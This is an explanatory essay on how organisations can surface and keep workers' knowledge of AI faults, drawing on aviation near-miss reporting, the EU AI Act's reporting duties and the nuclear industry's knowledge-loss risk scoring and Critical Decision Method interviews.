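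Because the flights are a random sample, the audits can also be used to estimate rates. Observers found an equipment malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Accident investigators named a malfunction as a factor in four of 26 accidents (15%), which is too few to show whether malfunctions are less common in accidents than on ordinary flights. But the audits show that crews routinely cope with malfunctions that would never appear in an accident report.

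They can also reveal a rule that almost nobody follows. An approach is "unstabilised" if, for example, the aircraft is still too fast or too high near the runway. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon such a landing and climb away. In the LOSA data, 97% of crews landed anyway, and 87% did so within all the normal limits. Of the 3% who climbed away, nearly all exceeded some limit while doing so, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

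The pilots behind these figures may be right that landing is often safer than a manoeuvre they rarely practise. Or they may have learned from many good landings that ignoring the rule does no harm, as the Buncefield supervisors could have learned from filling tanks past the alarm. Observation alone cannot show which explanation is correct, but it gives the airline a reason to find out. If the airline had relied on crews to report their own decisions, most crews would probably have seen nothing worth reporting.

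An observer cannot tell that a pilot is avoiding a mode he distrusts unless somebody asks the pilot about it. Pilots may also follow the rules more closely when observed. Each airline owns the results of its observations, so other airlines may never hear what it learned.

Sharing reports depends on trust. Many pilots report to programmes run by their airlines as well as to NASA. After one accident, reports from an airline programme appeared in a civil lawsuit, and some airlines then became reluctant to share theirs with the working group. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

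### Where an AI operator could report in 2026

A fault that one employer finds in an AI model could be a useful warning to others, as United's near miss could have been to TWA. But the public channels for reporting AI faults mostly pick them up after they cause harm. The AI Incident Database accepts cases in which an AI system nearly caused harm, but it depends heavily on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also collects incidents from the news. When people successfully compensate for an AI system's fault, it seldom makes the news. The AI Incident Database includes Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a dialysis patient in Nevada, but only because a journalist wrote about it years later.

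Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for organisations that use AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine. These organisations must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and must monitor how it works. If they have reason to think using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

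Article 73 requires the supplier to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. An incident is serious only if it has led to certain kinds of harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the supplier does not have to report a near miss.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

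Suppose a recruiter uses an AI system to rank job applicants. She notices that it marks down applicants who took time off to care for children, so she rereads those applications herself and corrects the ranking. Because nobody is harmed, there is no news story for the databases to record and no serious incident to report under Article 73. If she leaves and her successor trusts the ranking, the company may begin to discriminate against parents, and only then would there be an incident to report.

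Article 26 could reveal the fault earlier, because it can apply even if no one has been harmed. But the employer has to know about the problem, and the recruiter's corrections hide it. If she speaks up, the company may have to stop using the system, which gives a busy manager a reason not to ask. Requiring a competent overseer doesn't solve this, because she is already competent. The article doesn't require her employer to record what she has learned.

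A confidential channel like NASA's would help if she were afraid to speak, but not if she just sees the rereading as part of her job. An observer might still notice it, as with the insurance clerk's typing.

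## The nuclear industry's method for staff who are about to leave

The recruiter's employer could still learn about the rereading by asking her before she leaves. Nuclear power companies have done more than most employers to make such questioning systematic. The best-known method comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company in the southern United States that runs three nuclear plants.

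By the late 1990s, nuclear staff at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) were nearly 47 years old on average, and their average retirement age was 55. According to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006), about 35% of them retired over six years, and another 35% would become eligible within the next five. TVA's own overview, *Knowledge Retention*, adds that earlier cuts had removed the understudies who would once have taken over. Many of those close to retirement had built the plants they ran. TVA began work on the method in 1999, and its nuclear division introduced a version in 2002.

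TVA started with a voluntary questionnaire that asked employees when they planned to retire, which few employers ask. About 80% filled it in. TVA used the answers for planning, not for decisions about individuals.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe use of nuclear power, published the method in 2006 and updated it in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017). Plants in Ukraine and Bulgaria adapted the method, as did parts of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. In South Africa, Eskom's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management* requires managers at the Koeberg plant to score all their staff and review the risks every year. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a more recent IAEA guide to managing staff still recommends this kind of risk assessment.

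### Scoring the risk

The method has three steps: score the risk, choose how to keep the knowledge, and review the result. A manager scores the risk by rating each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon they will leave and how hard they would be to replace.

| Score | Time to departure | Difficulty of replacing the person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, undocumented knowledge specific to the site. Nobody is ready to take over, and a successor needs 3–5 years. |
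| 4 | Third year | Critical knowledge, but some documents exist or a few people at other sites share it. A successor needs 2–4 years. |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important knowledge that is documented or that others on site share. A recruit needs 1–2 years. |
| 2 | Fifth year | Clear procedures cover the work, or it is not critical. Training takes less than a year. |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common knowledge. Recruits are easy to find and need little training. |

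The manager then multiplies the two scores. A result of 20 to 25 is high priority, and the manager must immediately draw up a plan, with dates, for keeping the knowledge, training a replacement and letting that person work alongside the employee. Lower results require less urgent planning, and below 10 the manager need only consider whether the post will need to be filled.

Only three combinations reach 20 (5 × 4, 4 × 5 and 5 × 5), so very few people are in the top band. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) reports that 4 of 851 employees at TVA's Sequoyah plant were in that band and 699 were in the lowest.

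The warning may come too late for the posts that are hardest to fill. Someone rated 5 for difficulty could take five years to replace, but their total reaches 20 only in the third year before they leave. A year earlier the total is 15, and the manager is only supposed to think ahead.

### Two illustrations

Suppose a factory uses an AI system to look for cracks in photographs of welds, and two operators, Omar and Helen, check its answers.

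Omar will retire within a year, so he scores 5 for departure. A colleague at another site knows part of what he knows, so Omar scores 4 for difficulty. Multiplying the two scores gives 20, which means his manager has to start a plan immediately.

Helen is 38 and has no plan to leave, so she scores 1 for departure. Over several years she has learned which kinds of photograph the AI misreads, and nobody else knows this, so she scores 5 for difficulty. Her total is only 5. If she resigns next week, it will jump to 25, and her manager will have only her notice period to preserve her knowledge.

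Departures like Helen's are common enough to plan for. Boyles shows that Sequoyah expected to lose 62 people in the 2005 financial year, based partly on forecasts for the last three months. Of these, 45 were retirements, and the other 17, about 2% of the staff, were transfers or departures for other reasons. Sequoyah had five people rated 5 for difficulty. If each had a 2% chance of leaving this way each year, the chance of losing at least one of them within five years would be about 40%.

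The IAEA partly closes this gap by advising a plan for anyone rated 5 for difficulty, whatever their departure date. In 2005 Sequoyah decided to do this for the five people it had rated 5. The same rule would cover Helen, but only if her manager rates her rather than her job. If he reasons that the factory has a dozen inspection operators and can train a new one in under a year, he will give her a 2.

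A separate rating for knowledge that only one person holds would make this mistake less likely. The South Ukraine plant concluded from a trial that managers should distinguish a critical post from a person with unique knowledge. The Palo Verde plant in Arizona rates uniqueness separately and has found people with critical knowledge who were not close to retirement. The IAEA has a scale for uniqueness, from 1 (documented and known to several people in the department) to 5 (undocumented and known to nobody else in the industry).

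| Employee | Departure | Difficulty | Total | Held by one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 5 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Helen | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Helen, if her manager rates only the job | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If the factory required a plan for any 5 in the last column, it would start preserving Helen's knowledge while she still works there. ČEZ, a Czech power company, also rates how useful the knowledge will be in future. This rating would be worth copying for AI, because Helen's knowledge of one version doesn't need a three-month plan if the supplier will replace that version next month.

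### Choosing how to keep the knowledge

The second step begins with an interview to list what the person knows. Boyles includes a worksheet on which the manager scores each item from 1 to 5 for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery, then multiplies the three scores. This can show that less knowledge is at risk than people feared. TVA's plant managers worried about losing a systems engineer until they found that two or three colleagues knew each of his systems nearly as well.

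TVA and the IAEA list many ways to keep knowledge that needs saving. The table compares five of them for Helen's successor.

| Option | What her successor would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A list of known faults that he can look up | They leave out whatever she cannot put into words, and an update can make them wrong. |
| Shadowing, in which he watches her work | Habits she would not think to mention | He sees only the faults that come up while he is there. |
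| Overlap, in which both do the job and she corrects him | Practice in deciding for himself | The factory pays two people for one post. |
| Training on saved examples | Experience of many faults, including rare ones, in a short time | Somebody has to find and collect the examples first. |
| Redesign of the task | No need to know about the fault | It may be expensive, and it deals with one fault at a time. |

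The length of an overlap matters most for rare faults. If a fault occurs once every three months on average, a successor who shadows Helen for two weeks has about a 14% chance of seeing it. Shadowing her for three months would raise the chance to about 63%. He could see several examples in an hour by looking at photographs, if Helen or the factory had kept them.

Some skills are hard to teach except in person. One TVA foreman could judge the corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it with a wrench and listening. The company had him coach several colleagues and filmed him at work. The IAEA recommends this sort of combination because coaching alone leaves no record for others to consult.

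Redesign may be the cheapest option. TVA suggests that if only one person can still repair an old machine, replacing the machine may make more sense than replacing the person. Similarly, if glare makes the AI miss cracks, the factory might be able to move a lamp.

A plan from Sequoyah shows how these options fit together. A mechanical engineer there was the expert on T-Pipe, pipe-analysis software that no other plant used. He scored 5 × 4, or 20. His manager thought that a graduate could learn the program in about six months but would need two years of practice to answer urgent questions quickly. The plan called for outside courses, supervised trial tasks, mentoring, a reference library put together by the engineer, and a new hire to do the replacement's old job.

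Sequoyah drew up this plan in November 2003 and finished it in early 2006. Based on his score, the engineer was expected to have retired by then. In the meantime, another T-Pipe expert who was helping to train the newcomers moved to head office, but she continued to mentor them. The published plan covers analysis skills, procedures and handbooks, but it has no item on where the software goes wrong, which the engineers whose program could not handle hot pipes would have needed.

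### The Critical Decision Method

According to *Safeguards Knowledge Management & Retention at U.S. National Laboratories* (Haddal, Jones and colleagues, 2017), without an organised programme, staff receive critical knowledge only if they know whom to ask and what to ask about. A successor may not know there is anything to ask about.

TVA's interview covers general questions, tasks, facts and patterns. Some of its questions would suit an AI operator well, such as whether any sounds or readings seem to signal a problem but are routine. But many of the interview's questions ask for lists, and the IAEA warns that some critical steps are so ingrained that the expert may not recognise them as critical.

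The Critical Decision Method deals with this by asking about one real event in detail. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions. The interviewer takes the person through the same event several times, looking for something different each time. With Helen, it might go like this:

1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for a difficult case in which her experience changed the result. Helen picks a weld that the AI passed and she rejected, and tells the story without interruption.
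2. **Build the timeline.** The interviewer repeats the story back to her, and together they put the events in order. At 10:05 the AI passed the weld with 96% confidence. At 10:06 Helen opened the photograph, although the rules did not require it. At 10:08 she asked for a second photograph from the other side, and at 10:40 it showed a crack.
3. **Find the decision points.** These are the moments when she could have done something else. There are two here: opening the photograph and asking for another.
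4. **Ask what cues mattered.** Helen says that the photograph "looked wrong". The interviewer asks what a good one would have looked like. She answers that the grain of the metal should have been visible beside the weld, but glare had hidden it. Asked why she opened the photograph at all, she remembers that someone had moved a lamp that morning, which she had left out of her story.
5. **Ask what a novice would have done.** Helen thinks that a newcomer would have accepted the answer because the AI was so confident. The interviewer then changes the facts. If the glare had been well away from the weld, would she still have asked for a second photograph? She says no.

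The interviewer now has a rule for her successor: if glare hides the metal beside the weld, take another photograph from the other side, however confident the AI is. He also knows to watch for changes in the lighting, which the AI's logs would not show.

Other questions can help to find out when an operator overrides an AI:

- When did you last reject an answer that the AI was confident about?
- What had you noticed before you saw its answer?
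- What would have made you accept it?
- Which of its warnings do you usually ignore, and how do you know that you can?
- When did you last override it and turn out to be wrong?
- Which of your habits date from before the last update?

The question about being wrong is important because people tend to choose incidents that show them at their best. An interviewer who hears only about successes may write down a rule that causes many needless checks.

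In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the method to recover similar knowledge from nurses who cared for premature and sick newborns and put some of their judgements down to intuition. The nurses' stories revealed specific signs of infection, some of which were not in the medical literature at the time.

An interview can still produce a wrong rule. Helen may misremember the morning, or give a sensible reason she thought of only afterwards. She also cannot report a cause she never noticed, as with the impurity in Fogbank. The factory should therefore test her rule by finding saved photographs with glare beside the weld and counting how often the AI missed a crack.

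### Testing a successor's calibration

The factory could use the same photographs to test whether her successor has learned where to trust the AI. It could collect 100 of them, with the AI's original answers, and ask Helen and her successor which answers they would accept and which they would check. At 30 seconds per photograph, the test would take each of them 50 minutes, so Helen could do it even in her last week.

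| Kind of photograph | Number | AI errors | Helen checks (errors caught) | Successor checks (errors caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare beside the weld | 20 | 14 | 19 (13) | 6 (5) |
| Weld repaired earlier | 20 | 8 | 16 (7) | 17 (7) |
| Ordinary | 60 | 2 | 5 (1) | 31 (1) |
| All | 100 | 24 | 40 (21) | 54 (13) |

In this made-up result, Helen's successor checks more photographs than she does but catches fewer errors. He needs to learn about glare. Telling him to be more careful would not help, because he already checks half of the ordinary photographs for almost no benefit. He is already as good as Helen on repaired welds, so the factory need not spend any of her last week on them.

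Needless checks should be counted as well as errors caught, because a successor could catch all 24 errors by checking everything. Helen makes 19 needless checks here and her successor makes 41. Whether that is too many depends on how much work a check takes compared with the harm a missed crack could do.

The factory needs to know the right answer for each photograph from some other source, such as an X-ray of the weld. If it relied on Helen's opinion, the test would only measure how far her successor agrees with her. The factory should also tell Helen and her successor that the test contains far more errors than a normal day's work, or they may trust the AI too much. The ordinary photographs contain only two errors, so the test gives almost no evidence of who is better at spotting errors in them.

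After some training, the successor should take the test again with different photographs, because he may remember the answers to the first set. The factory can use the same collection to test updates. If a new version reads photographs with glare correctly, the operators can stop making the extra checks.

### What the programmes have achieved

The third step is a regular review, which the IAEA recommends at least once a year. Palo Verde checks its plans every quarter. An employer that uses AI would also need to review its plans each time the AI is updated.

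Reviews have produced plenty of figures, but most of them count participation.

| Organisation | Participation | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah | 851 employees scored; 10 people interviewed in the first round | Two retired after the plant had recorded their knowledge. |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 225 employees checked; 58 needed further action | None |
| South Ukraine | 30 key experts found among about 1,275 staff | Managers in the trial departments approved of the method. |
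| Rosatom's research institutes | More than 300 experts identified; 9 multimedia courses made | None |
| Palo Verde | 2,254 to 2,441 employees scored each year; 10 to 36 rated high risk | An industry body rated the plant "excellent". |

A fall in the number of high-risk employees also does not necessarily mean that they have passed on their knowledge. Four of the first ten at Sequoyah dropped out of the top band because they put off retiring. The delay gave the plant more time, but it would have lowered their scores whether or not they had taught anyone.

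The IAEA suggests that a programme could count as successful if the plant carries out more than 80% of its plans. A plant could reach that target without any successor becoming better at the job. TVA proposes a better measure, steady or improving performance despite departures, but its overview gives no figures for it.

Palo Verde comes closest to providing evidence of an outcome. It began scoring its staff when the plant was performing poorly and regulators were watching it closely, and its performance improved between 2008 and 2013. But a plant in trouble usually changes many things at once, and the IAEA report does not separate the effect of this programme from the rest. Employees of Palo Verde, ČEZ, Kozloduy and South Ukraine helped draft or review the report, so its case studies are not independent. The report also says that implementation "is often a weak point".

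None of this shows that the method fails. A large employer could test it by randomly choosing which departing operators get a full interview and an overlap with their successors, and giving the others the usual handover. It could then compare the successors' results on saved cases.

### Costs, and the experts whom managers miss

At ten minutes per person, scoring Sequoyah's 851 employees would take only about 142 hours. The interviews take longer, and they use the time of people the plant can least spare. The IAEA therefore also offers a form that employees can fill in themselves, although it warns that a manager may need to follow up on the answers.

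Overlap is the most expensive part. For an operator on $80,000 a year, three months of overlap would cost about $20,000. If each missed crack costs $5,000 to put right, the overlap has to prevent four to pay for itself. TVA was under pressure to cut labour costs and did not expect to fill every vacancy, which would make it hard to pay two people for one post.

The method also depends on managers knowing who the experts are. The IAEA warns them against giving people high scores just because they perform well, and asks the management team to review the scores together. With AI, scoring an expert too low may be the more dangerous mistake, because an operator who quietly corrects an AI's errors can make her own job look simple. The joint review will not help if none of the managers has noticed her corrections.

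The scale for difficulty makes this mistake easier, because a job with clear, up-to-date procedures gets only a 2. South Ukraine decided the assessment was less important for the staff who run the plant, because they had full procedures, trained reserves and systematic training. That may be right for a reactor, but an AI operator could get a low score because her job has a clear, up-to-date manual, even if the manual leaves out her most valuable workarounds.

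Helen also has more reason than Omar to keep what she knows to herself. Cullen and her colleagues argue that workers withhold knowledge to protect their bargaining position, and Omar will not need his for much longer. The IAEA lists the fear of no longer being needed among the reasons people don't share knowledge. ČEZ tries to overcome such reluctance with conference trips, bonuses and an annual prize for the best report. Kozloduy saw no need for extra rewards.

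A manager can look for overlooked experts without relying on his own opinion. The IAEA suggests asking an employee's colleagues and the people who depend on that employee's work. If his staff operate an AI system, he could ask each operator whom they go to when an answer looks odd. He could also check whether more errors get through when Helen is on holiday. One two-week holiday may be too short to show a clear difference, but several together might show one.
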